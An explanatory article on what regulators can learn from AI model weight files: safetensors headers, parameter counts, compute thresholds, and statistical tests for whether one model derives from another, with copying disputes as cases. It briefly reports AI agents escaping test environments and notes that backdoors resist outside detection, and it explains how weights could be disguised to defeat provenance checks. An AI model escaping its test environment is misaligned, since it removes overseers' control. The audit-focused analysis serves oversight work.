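# Regulator access to AI model weights: what inspecting the files can and cannot show

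## What model weights are and the kinds of access an auditor can have

Model weights are the numbers in an artificial intelligence (AI) model that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, may have hundreds of billions of them. Developers store the weights in ordinary files, often in a format called safetensors, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model. Most leading developers keep the files of their best models secret. Others let anyone download the files of their models, which are called open-weight models.

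The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists model weights among the things a regulator may demand, along with programming interfaces, source code and the machines that host a model. A public auditor might want to know how large a model is, where it came from, what its developer trained it on, what it can do, whether anything is hidden in it, and whether it is the model the public uses. Some of the answers are in the weight files, others appear only when the model runs, and a few require information beyond the weights. These differences come from how a language model works.

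### From text to probabilities

A language model works on numbers, so a small program called the tokenizer first converts the text. It splits the text into tokens, which are short words, fragments of longer ones, or punctuation marks. "Inspection" might become "inspect" and "ion". The tokenizer then replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up that number in its first table of weights and gets a list of numbers, typically several thousand, that represents the token.

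The list then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, and each layer multiplies it by matrices (rectangular arrays) of weights. Each output number is the sum of the input numbers, each multiplied by its own weight. For example, inputs of 2 and −1 with weights of 0.5 and 3 give 1 − 3 = −2. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 therefore needs 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. Between multiplications the layer applies a fixed non-linear function, without which a single matrix could replace them all, and a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They depend on the input and exist only while the model runs, so the weight file does not contain them.

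After the last layer, one more matrix gives a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

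Training decides what the weights are. They start out as random numbers. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, looks at the probability the model assigned to the token that really came next, and computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. A true token at 24% means a loss of about 1.4; at 90% the loss would be about 0.1. The program then works out the gradient, which is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

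new weight = old weight − η × (gradient for that weight), where η is a small step size.

Developers train large models this way on trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an existing model with new examples, and developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Gradients, like activations, are computed for a particular piece of text and are not stored in the weights file.

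This process doesn't label the weights with the facts or skills they serve, and a single weight may contribute to many of them. A person can therefore see every weight in a model and still not know how the model will behave.

### What surrounds the weights

To run a model, an auditor needs three things besides the weights: source code that carries out the multiplications in the right order, a short configuration file that gives the number of layers and their dimensions, and a tokenizer file that specifies which number stands for which token. Publishers of open-weight models normally supply these or rely on code that is already public.

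A finished product also has a system prompt, which is standing text that the developer places before whatever the user types. Filters, or classifiers, screen questions and answers, and are often separate models with their own weights. Tools let the model search the web or run programs, and scaffolding is software that calls the model repeatedly to carry out a long task. A developer can change any of these without changing the model's weights, and the change may matter a good deal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that scaffolding can significantly affect performance while the underlying model stays the same. They add that an evaluator who knows the system prompt can better tell whether a model lacks an ability or an instruction is holding it back.

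An outsider who can only send questions to a product has trouble separating these parts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter, which such an auditor cannot study apart from the model behind it. An auditor with only the weights gets the model without the filters, prompt and tools that shape what the public sees.

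A model does not need its training data or training logs (the developer's records of settings, interruptions and changes in the loss) to run, and the weight file does not list the contents of either. Casper and colleagues classify access to these, along with source code and documentation, as "outside-the-box" access. They argue that even complete access to a model's internals does not let an auditor evaluate the data or methods used to make it.

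### Three grades of work on weights

"Access to weights" is a loose phrase, because an auditor can do three quite different things with them.

- **Static inspection** means reading the contents of a weight file, or comparing them with those of another file, without running the model. It needs storage and an ordinary computer.
- **Running the weights** means loading the file on suitable hardware, which for the largest models is a cluster of specialised chips, so that the model answers. The auditor can record activations and compute gradients along the way. The weights stay as they were.
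- **Fine-tuning** changes the weights and so produces a new model. An auditor does this to find out what abilities lie beneath a model's refusals, or what a user could turn the model into.

An auditor may have custody of the weights, meaning a copy on machines it controls, or supervised access, meaning it works on weights that stay on machines run by the developer or a trusted third party. All three grades are possible in principle under either arrangement.

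The research literature mostly classifies access by how much of a model's interior an outsider may see. With black-box access, the outsider sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the interior, and white-box access gives a full view. Charnock and colleagues built on these terms in January 2026 because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code for developers, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without a practical definition of the term. Their taxonomy treats access to the model, information about it and time to examine it as separate axes, then combines them into three cumulative access levels, AL1 to AL3.

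| Level | Access to the model | Information, for example | Time | Work on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | None directly: the developer runs the model and the evaluator sees text |
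| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the software picks tokens, token probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations, methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Fine-tuning, and a partial view of the running model |
| AL3, white-box | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Running and fine-tuning in full |

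The last column omits static inspection because Charnock and colleagues do not list reading the weight file as a method, even at AL3. The omission makes sense because they wanted to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator has to run the model to find out. But it makes the levels poorly suited to questions about a model's size or ancestry. No level describes the access of a regulator who has the file but no hardware to run it, and an evaluator at AL3 may never see the file.

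Casper and colleagues call the second case "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access allows except copying the parameters.

Researchers define grey-box access differently. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for de facto white-box access and above. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function (a different definition of what counts as an error) as white-box. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box access" without a list of the methods the auditor could use.

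More access on one axis does not make up for a lack of it on another. Charnock and colleagues argue that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, remains very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. Deep access is also of little use to a team without the time to exploit it. The 20 business days in the table come from the Code of Practice, which treats them as adequate for most evaluations. In 2025, however, the UK's testing institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers matched AL1 to AL3 to the Code themselves, using public information, and expect to revise the match. Whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit remains in dispute.

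### Who the public auditors are

A public auditor may be a regulator, a government testing institute, or an expert appointed by either. The clearest example of a regulator is the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documentation, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures through the Office.

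The Office has started by requesting answers and documents, not by inspecting weight files. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates its first formal information requests to 29 August. In early November the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that requests for information always come first and that investigations may follow.

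The European Commission may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts do not automatically disqualify them. The rule is sensible but may be awkward in a small field, because private evaluators such as Apollo Research gained much of their experience by testing developers' models before release.

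Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the government's science department, has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in British AI safety policy. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), also carries the committee's warning that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release.

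The warning had a recent cause. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the episode, which ended a month later. AISI said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, he added that a country in Britain's position had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". An institute that tests by agreement can lose access through a decision it has no part in. A regulator with legal powers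 can at least set terms and a deadline, and the developer risks a fine if it ignores them.

The American counterpart also tests by agreement. It appears in most of the literature as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not published it.

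Companies have sometimes voluntarily given evaluators more than the ability to chat with a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters work and where they are weak. Charnock and colleagues treat this as part of the current state of the art, but as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

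## What the file itself shows about size and design

An auditor with an ordinary laptop can learn a model's size and most of its design from a short text header at the start of the weight file. The header does not show how much computing power went into training, a quantity some laws use to decide which models need the closest supervision.

### How a safetensors file is laid out

Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public library of open-weight models, devised the safetensors format. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, every file has three parts, in this order:

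1. The first eight bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes are the header. It is written in JSON, a common text format that pairs names with values. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type (for instance, 16-bit or 32-bit), a shape such as 4,096 by 4,096, and two offsets that mark where the tensor's data begin and end. The developer may add an entry named `__metadata__` with any text it likes.
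3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers, one tensor after another.

Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, part of the source code that reads and writes these files, includes a complete example only 96 bytes long. Its first eight bytes hold the number 64. The next 64 bytes are this header:

`{"attn.0":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1,2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]}}`

The file therefore has one tensor, named "attn.0", with 1 × 2 × 3 = 6 numbers. F32 means that each number takes up 32 bits, or four bytes, so the six numbers, 0 to 5, fill the last 24 bytes of the file. A leading model's header works the same way but has hundreds or thousands of entries. Developers usually split a large model over several files, each with its own header.

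The loading program rejects a file whose header does not match its contents. It checks that the first tensor starts at byte 0 of the data, that each later tensor starts where the previous one ended, and that the last tensor ends where the file ends. It also checks that each tensor's length in bytes matches its shape and number type. A developer who wanted a model to look twice as large would therefore have to supply twice as many numbers, and could not hide extra data between the tensors or after them. The program does not check the numbers, which may be nonsense. The format also forbids two tensors with the same name, but Hugging Face warns that some reading programs may not enforce this, so an auditor should use one that does.

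Anyone with access to a model file can read its header without downloading the rest. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* gives a short program that fetches the first eight bytes of the file, works out the header's length, and then fetches only the header. The company uses this method to display model sizes on its website. A regulator that only wanted to know the size of a secret model could ask the developer for the header, which contains no weights, but it would have to trust that the header belonged to the real model.

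### Safe loading and safe behaviour

The "safe" in safetensors means safe for the computer that opens the file. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saves weights by default with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, which the computer carries out when somebody loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that delete documents or send data over the internet.

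A safetensors file contains only text and numbers, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. Hugging Face compares the format with nine alternatives, and its main objection to pickle is that it "runs arbitrary code". The comparison's author admits to a personal and probably biased view, but this objection is not controversial. The safetensors loader is about 400 lines long, compared with roughly 210,000 for H5, an older format, so an auditor can realistically read it all before using it to open a file from a company under investigation.

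This protection covers only the weight file. Some models come with their own Python code, which an auditor has to run in order to run the model. For example, a configuration file on Hugging Face for a model of the MiniMax M2 type refers to a Python module, "modeling_minimax_m2", that builds the model. An auditor should read such code before running it, or run it on an isolated machine.

A file that loads safely can still contain a model that behaves harmfully. If a developer trained a model to write insecure software, its weights would load as safely as a harmless model's, because loading only copies the numbers into memory. Any harm would come later, from what the model does with an input.

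### Counting the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and is far behind today's leading models, but its header is public and simple. The header lists 291 tensors. Each of the model's 32 identically structured layers has nine, and the other three are outside the layers. The table lists the tensors in one layer.

| Tensor | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
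| Key matrix | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| Value matrix | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| Attention output matrix | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| Gate matrix | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 |
| Up matrix | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58,720,256 |
| Down matrix | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58,720,256 |
| Two scaling vectors | 4,096 each | 8,192 |
| **One layer** | | **218,112,000** |

The query, key, value and output matrices carry out attention. The gate, up and down matrices form the feed-forward block, which expands each token's list of 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then shrinks it back to 4,096. The scaling vectors keep the numbers within a steady range.

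Outside the layers are two matrices of 128,256 by 4,096, one row for each token in the vocabulary. They are the lookup table at the start of the model and the scoring matrix at the end. One last scaling vector has 4,096 entries. The whole model is therefore:

32 × 218,112,000 + 2 × (128,256 × 4,096) + 4,096 = 8,030,261,248 parameters.

The header gives the number type as BF16, a 16-bit format, so each parameter takes up two bytes and the whole model takes up about 16 GB. An auditor can work this out without help from Meta, and can also find the vocabulary size, the number of layers and the width of each layer.

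### Stored numbers and trained parameters

The count is exact for the numbers in the file, but some of them may not be parameters. Hugging Face lists GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, at 137,022,720 parameters, and the tensor shapes in Hugging Face's test code add up to the same figure. That total includes 12 fixed masks, one in each layer, that prevent the model from using later tokens. Each mask is a 1,024 by 1,024 tensor that training never changes. Without the masks, GPT-2 has 124,439,808 parameters, so the published count is about 10% too high.

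In other files, an inspector can identify the masks by their number type. The same list shows GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, with about 20.6 billion 16-bit numbers and 184,549,376 stored as 8-bit whole numbers. The second figure equals 44 masks of 2,048 by 2,048, one for each of the model's 44 layers.

Compression causes a larger error when file size alone is used to estimate how many parameters a model has. Developers often publish a version of a model with fewer bits for each weight, which needs less memory but is somewhat less accurate. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.1 terabytes at two bytes each. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* gives a size of about 610 GB for the 4-bit version, and between 233 and 378 GB for more heavily compressed versions from another company, Unsloth.

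Four bits for each of 1.05 trillion weights would come to 525 GB, and a good part of the rest is probably scale factors, which 4-bit formats store for small blocks of weights. Even the shapes can mislead an auditor, because some of these formats pack two 4-bit weights into one 8-bit number. The header then lists half as many numbers as there are weights, and adding up the shapes would give little more than half the model's true size. The MiniMax M2 configuration file mentioned above declares a packed format of this kind, so the auditor has to read that file as well.

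### What the shapes leave open

Several settings in a model's configuration file leave no mark on the shapes.

A weights file doesn't always show how many attention heads a model has. Attention runs as several parallel calculations, or heads, each working on its own slice of the query numbers. The query matrix in Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers, enough for 32 heads of 128 or 64 heads of 64. The key matrix produces 1,024, enough for 8 heads of 128 or 16 heads of 64. An auditor can therefore see that there are four times as many query heads as key heads, but not that the model has 32 and 8. Some newer designs include a small tensor exactly as long as one head, which lets an auditor work out the number of heads, but Llama 3.1 has none.

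The auditor also cannot safely guess from common practice. Many designers set the size of each head by dividing the model's width by the number of heads. The MiniMax M2 file lists a width of 3,072 and 48 heads, which would give a head size of 64, but it sets the head size at 128.

Other settings affect how much text the model can handle. The configuration file of another model on Hugging Face specifies for each layer whether attention covers the whole text or only a recent stretch of it. Both kinds of layer can use matrices of the same shape. The file also sets the maximum length, 262,144 tokens, as a number that someone could change without touching the weights.

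The most important of these settings for regulation is the number of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small matrix called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring ones run. The parameters used to process a token are the model's active parameters, and they may be a small fraction of the total.

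The weight file contains the matrices of every expert, so an auditor can count the experts, but the number that run for each token is a setting in the configuration file. Two models' configuration files each list 256 experts per layer, but MiniMax M2 uses eight of them for each token and the other model uses four.

Large 4 shows how much this can matter. Mistral (2026) gives it 1.05 trillion parameters in total and 52 billion active ones. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports from the model's published description that each token passes through 4 of 128 experts, plus one shared expert that always runs. These figures are enough for a rough breakdown. If E is the number of parameters in all the selectable experts and R is the number in everything else, both in billions, then:

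R + E = 1,050

R + (4/128) × E = 52

Solving gives about 1,030 billion for E and 20 billion for R. Four experts contribute about 32 billion active parameters. Changing the setting from four to eight would raise the total active count from about 52 billion to about 84 billion without changing the weight file.

An auditor with suitable hardware could try different settings and see which gives the best predictions, since a model normally works best with the settings its developer used in training. An auditor without hardware has to trust the configuration file. The file may also omit a setting, because the software can fill it in from defaults in its own code. For example, one of NVIDIA's libraries includes defaults for the "mistral4" model type, such as 128 experts, four experts per token and 32 attention heads, which may differ from Large 4's own settings.

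### Whether a file can show that training crossed a compute threshold

Some AI laws apply stricter duties to models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In the EU the number is 10^25. Engineers estimate the total with a simple rule:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each active weight for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more. The rule leaves out some of the work of attention, which grows with the length of the text, so it gives a slightly low figure for models trained on long documents.

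Large 4 is a useful test because its weights are public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported their release on 29 October. Sources disagree on its active count. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives 49 billion, while Mistral's documentation gives 52 billion. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, explains that the higher figure includes the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back. To reach 10^25 operations, Mistral would have needed this many training tokens:

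| Parameters used in the rule | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 49 billion (active) | 34 trillion |
| 52 billion (active, with the token matrices) | 32 trillion |
| 1.05 trillion (total, used by mistake) | 1.6 trillion |

The choice between the two active counts hardly affects the result, but using the total by mistake, as in the last row, changes it greatly. The mistake is easy to make because the total is the only count the weight file provides. If Mistral had used 5 trillion tokens, training with 49 billion active parameters would have taken about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, well under the threshold. An auditor who used the total would get 3.2 × 10^25 and conclude that Mistral had crossed it.

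The correct active count does not settle the question either, because the weight file does not record the number of training tokens. Training changes the values of the weights but doesn't add more weights, so a model has the same header after one trillion tokens as after forty trillion. Between Large 4's preview and its release, Mistral gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Mistral describes both versions as one-trillion-parameter models, and a parameter count would not reveal the extra training.

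A model's small size can make it unlikely that its training crossed the threshold of 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 8B uses all its parameters for every token and would have needed about 208 trillion training tokens to reach it, six times as many as Large 4. For a model as large as Large 4, an auditor needs evidence from outside the file to tell whether training crossed the threshold.

Some of that evidence is public. Franzen reports that Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, though Maier and Lautier give 3,800. For 4,000 chips to perform 10^25 operations in 60 days, each would have to average about 4.8 × 10^14 operations a second. That is roughly a fifth of the chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision, and large training runs can achieve that fraction or more. Large 4 is therefore probably close to the threshold and may well be over it. The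 estimate is rough because the chips may have been idle or doing other work for part of the two months, and it is unclear which stages of training the reports cover.

Mistral's own records should include the number of training tokens and the hours the chips ran, which would replace this guesswork with a figure. But news.at found nothing in the company's documents on how Large 4 is classed under the EU's rules. A regulator trying to settle the point should ask for the training logs first, since the weights would not help much.

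### Names and metadata

Tensor names make a header much easier to read. An auditor who sees "self_attn.q_proj" in Llama's header knows at once that the tensor is a query matrix. But the loading program treats the name as a plain string and never checks that it describes the tensor.

Tensor names can mislead even when nobody intends them to. The masks in GPT-2 are named "attn.bias", although a bias is normally a trained parameter and other tensors in the same file with "bias" in their names are biases. GPT-2 also stores its query, key and value matrices side by side in one 768 by 2,304 tensor, while Llama stores them as three separate tensors. To tell what a tensor is for, an auditor has to read the code that uses it.

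The metadata entry deserves even less trust. In GPT-2's file, it contains only a note that the weights are in PyTorch's format. A developer could add a line saying that it trained the model on 5 trillion tokens, or that another company made the model, and the file would still load.

A short script can rename every tensor in a file. If the developer changes the loading code to match, the model will give the same answers as before. A developer could do this to disguise a copied model, so the names are weak evidence of where a model came from. An auditor can rely on the shapes and byte counts to describe the file, but the names and metadata are only labels the developer chose.

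## Whether one model was derived from another

Static inspection works best when an auditor has two weight files and wants to know whether one model was derived from the other. The answer may settle whether a developer broke a licence, or whether a government that paid for a home-grown model got one. A properly conducted comparison has a known error rate.

### Why related models stay close

Two developers who train separately start from different random weights. Even if both use Llama 3.1 8B's design and the same training text, nothing in training makes a given weight in one model match the weight in the same position in the other. The two models may predict text equally well with entirely different weights.

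Fine-tuning adjusts a model's finished weights in small steps. Prime Intellect, for example, made INTELLECT-3 by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu AI. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by the South Korean company Sionic AI, compared the two models' scaling vectors and found an average difference of about 0.0005 in the first layer and about 0.000001 forty layers further on. In most layers, more than 90% of the values had not changed.

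The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b, it is

cos(a, b) = Σ a(i) × b(i) / √(Σ a(i)² × Σ b(i)²).

A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Two unrelated lists of n numbers centred on zero typically score within about 1/√n of zero. The query matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the matrices of two unrelated models should score within about 1/4,096, or 0.0002, of zero. A model and its fine-tuned copy should score close to 1.

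### How a simple comparison goes wrong

A simple comparison can miss a copy. A feed-forward block consists of units, 14,336 of them in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each unit j has a row g(j) in the gate matrix, a row u(j) in the up matrix and a column d(j) in the down matrix. For an input x, the block's output is

Σ d(j) × σ(g(j)·x) × (u(j)·x), with the sum running over all units j,

where σ is a fixed non-linear function. A sum comes out the same in any order, so a developer can shuffle the units and the model will answer as before. The weights will look quite different, however. The list (3, −1, 2) and its own reordering (−1, 2, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.07. Rescaling does similar damage, because doubling u(j) and halving d(j) also leaves the output alone. A short script can do both to a stolen model.

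Comparing scaling vectors can also lead to the opposite mistake, seeing a copy where there is none, because their entries usually start training at 1 and stay positive. For example, suppose two unrelated vectors each have entries with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The average product of an entry from each is 1 × 1 = 1, and the average square of an entry is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04. Their cosine similarity will therefore be about 1/1.04, or 0.96, even though they share only their average. Subtracting each vector's mean before comparing them corrects for this. The result is the Pearson correlation, which would be close to zero here.

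Individual entries can coincide too. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) reports how many values are identical in the scaling vectors of five small public models, taken from their safetensors files. In one vector of Llama 3.2 1B, 345 of the 2,048 entries had the same value, probably because 16-bit storage rounds nearby numbers together. A few matching entries in one layer are therefore no evidence of copying. But no two positions had the same values in all 33 of the model's vectors, so an auditor could identify each position by its values across the vectors and use this to undo some kinds of reordering.

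### A test with a known error rate

Shuffling can also help the auditor. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out how often unrelated models would look alike by chance. The auditor measures the distance between models A and B, then shuffles A's units at random and measures again, say 99 times. If the two models started from separate random weights, each order of A's units is equally likely to be the closest to B, so the original order has a 1% chance. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, the original order should be the closest by a wide margin.

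That 1% is a p-value, the chance that unrelated models would match at least this well. With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot go below 1%, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster method. It pairs each row of A's up matrix with the most similar row of B's. In related models, row 1 pairs with row 1, row 2 with row 2, and so on, while in unrelated models the rows pair at random. A standard formula gives the probability that random pairs would line up this well. The method then combines the results from all the layers.

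The team tried these tests on 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama design. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related, and the tests identified every one. The related pairs in their main results had p-values of about 2 × 10^-308, the smallest value the software could store, while the unrelated pairs had p-values between 0.16 and 0.88 on the weights and activations. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. The method also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The test found no relation between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B (p = 0.57), although Meta made both and they have the same general design.

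An auditor who could compare only the models' answers, and not their weights, would have done worse. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the first Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

The error rate does not depend on the training data, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer of the suspect model. But a developer who shuffles the model's units after fine-tuning will get an unremarkable p-value. A very low p-value is strong evidence of a relation, while a high one is weak evidence against one if the developer had a reason to hide it. At a 1% threshold, an auditor checking the 141 unrelated pairs should expect one or two false alarms, so it makes sense to demand a far smaller p-value, which related models easily reach.

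Zhu and colleagues have a second test for cases where the developer may have disguised a model's origin. It matches the gate rows of the two models and the up rows separately, by the activations they produce, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Shuffling moves both rows of a unit together, so it doesn't affect the result. The test goes beyond static inspection because the auditor has to run the models to get the activations. Its error rate has been checked by experiment but not proven. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its output behaved as a p-value should. It also gave very small p-values when the team replaced each of the 32 feed-forward blocks in a Llama 2 descendant, one at a time, with a new block twice as wide and trained from scratch to imitate the old one.

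Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data with the same recipe but different random starts, to see whether the test would wrongly link them. The values were 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. Zhu and colleagues read these as ordinary variation, and four values are too few to establish a trend. But developers train on trillions of tokens, so the check is worth running for longer to see whether the values keep falling.

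The same test can find parts taken from another model. Meta made the smaller Llama 3.2 models by cutting down layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which ones. A related comparison of the weights showed that StripedHyena, a model with a different overall design, shares its token table and some attention matrices with Mistral 7B.

### Yi-34B and Pangu Pro MoE

Public accusations of copying have mostly rested on weaker evidence. In November 2023, a developer who posts as ehartford pointed out on Hugging Face that Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, had the same structure as Meta's Llama except for the names of two tensors. Investors had recently valued 01.AI at $1 billion (TechNode, 2023), and the story spread that a celebrated start-up had passed off American work as its own.

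01.AI agreed within days to restore Llama's tensor names, and called the change an oversight. Another user, chargoddard, republished the model as *Yi-34B-Llama* with the tensors renamed, and it loaded in standard Llama code. That proves that the two designs are compatible, but not that 01.AI used Meta's weights. The developer who raised the matter did not think it had. He said that models may share an architecture while their training data are "completely different", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model*. EleutherAI agreed, adding that nearly all language models have very similar architectures and that most of Llama 2's innovations were already in the research literature. The dispute was about credit and convenience. Anyone can edit tensor names, so they could not have shown whether the weights were copied.

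The claim against Huawei did concern the weights. On 4 July 2025, an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub about Pangu Pro MoE, Huawei's 72-billion-parameter open model. The paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the model's attention parameters and those of Qwen 2.5 14B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. zhangxinyue (2025) writes that the post also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code, "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

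Huawei's research lab replied the next day that it had trained the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips and had not continued the training of anyone else's model. As for the copyright line, the lab said it had referred to other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. Purported whistle-blowers then made claims of their own, and Huawei defended the model again. No independent body is known to have ruled on the dispute.

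The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which open-source licences generally allow, but it is weak evidence about where the weights came from. The correlation of 0.927 is harder to judge. Comparing distributions works even if the units have been shuffled, but it reduces millions of weights to a short summary for each layer, and these summaries may vary with depth in similar ways in many models. Interpreting the correlation therefore requires comparing it with those for a large number of unrelated pairs. Since both models are open, anyone can still run a better test, ideally by searching for individual Qwen units inside Pangu's experts.

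### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

In South Korea, government support depended on whether a model was derived from another. The Ministry of Science and ICT had picked five teams to build national foundation models and was supplying them with graphics processors and data. The teams belonged to LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI (an offshoot of the game company NCSoft), and a start-up called Upstage. The ministry's guidance defined an eligible model as one that a Korean team had designed and trained itself, which ruled out fine-tuned foreign models.

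On 1 January 2026, two weeks before the first results, Sionic AI's chief executive, Ko Suk-hyun, accused Upstage of building its entry, Solar Open 100B, on Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. He cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the models' scaling vectors, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. Sionic AI's later account gives the figure as 0.99.

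Neither number is remarkable, because two unrelated vectors will reach 96.8% if their entries vary by about 18% around the mean, slightly less than in the example above. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, compared the method to calling one English dictionary a copy of another because both contain the alphabet. Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told KoreaTechDesk that cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism.

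Sionic AI then repeated the comparison with the means removed, and added three pairs of models whose relationship nobody disputes.

| Models | Relation | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned copy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open 100B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
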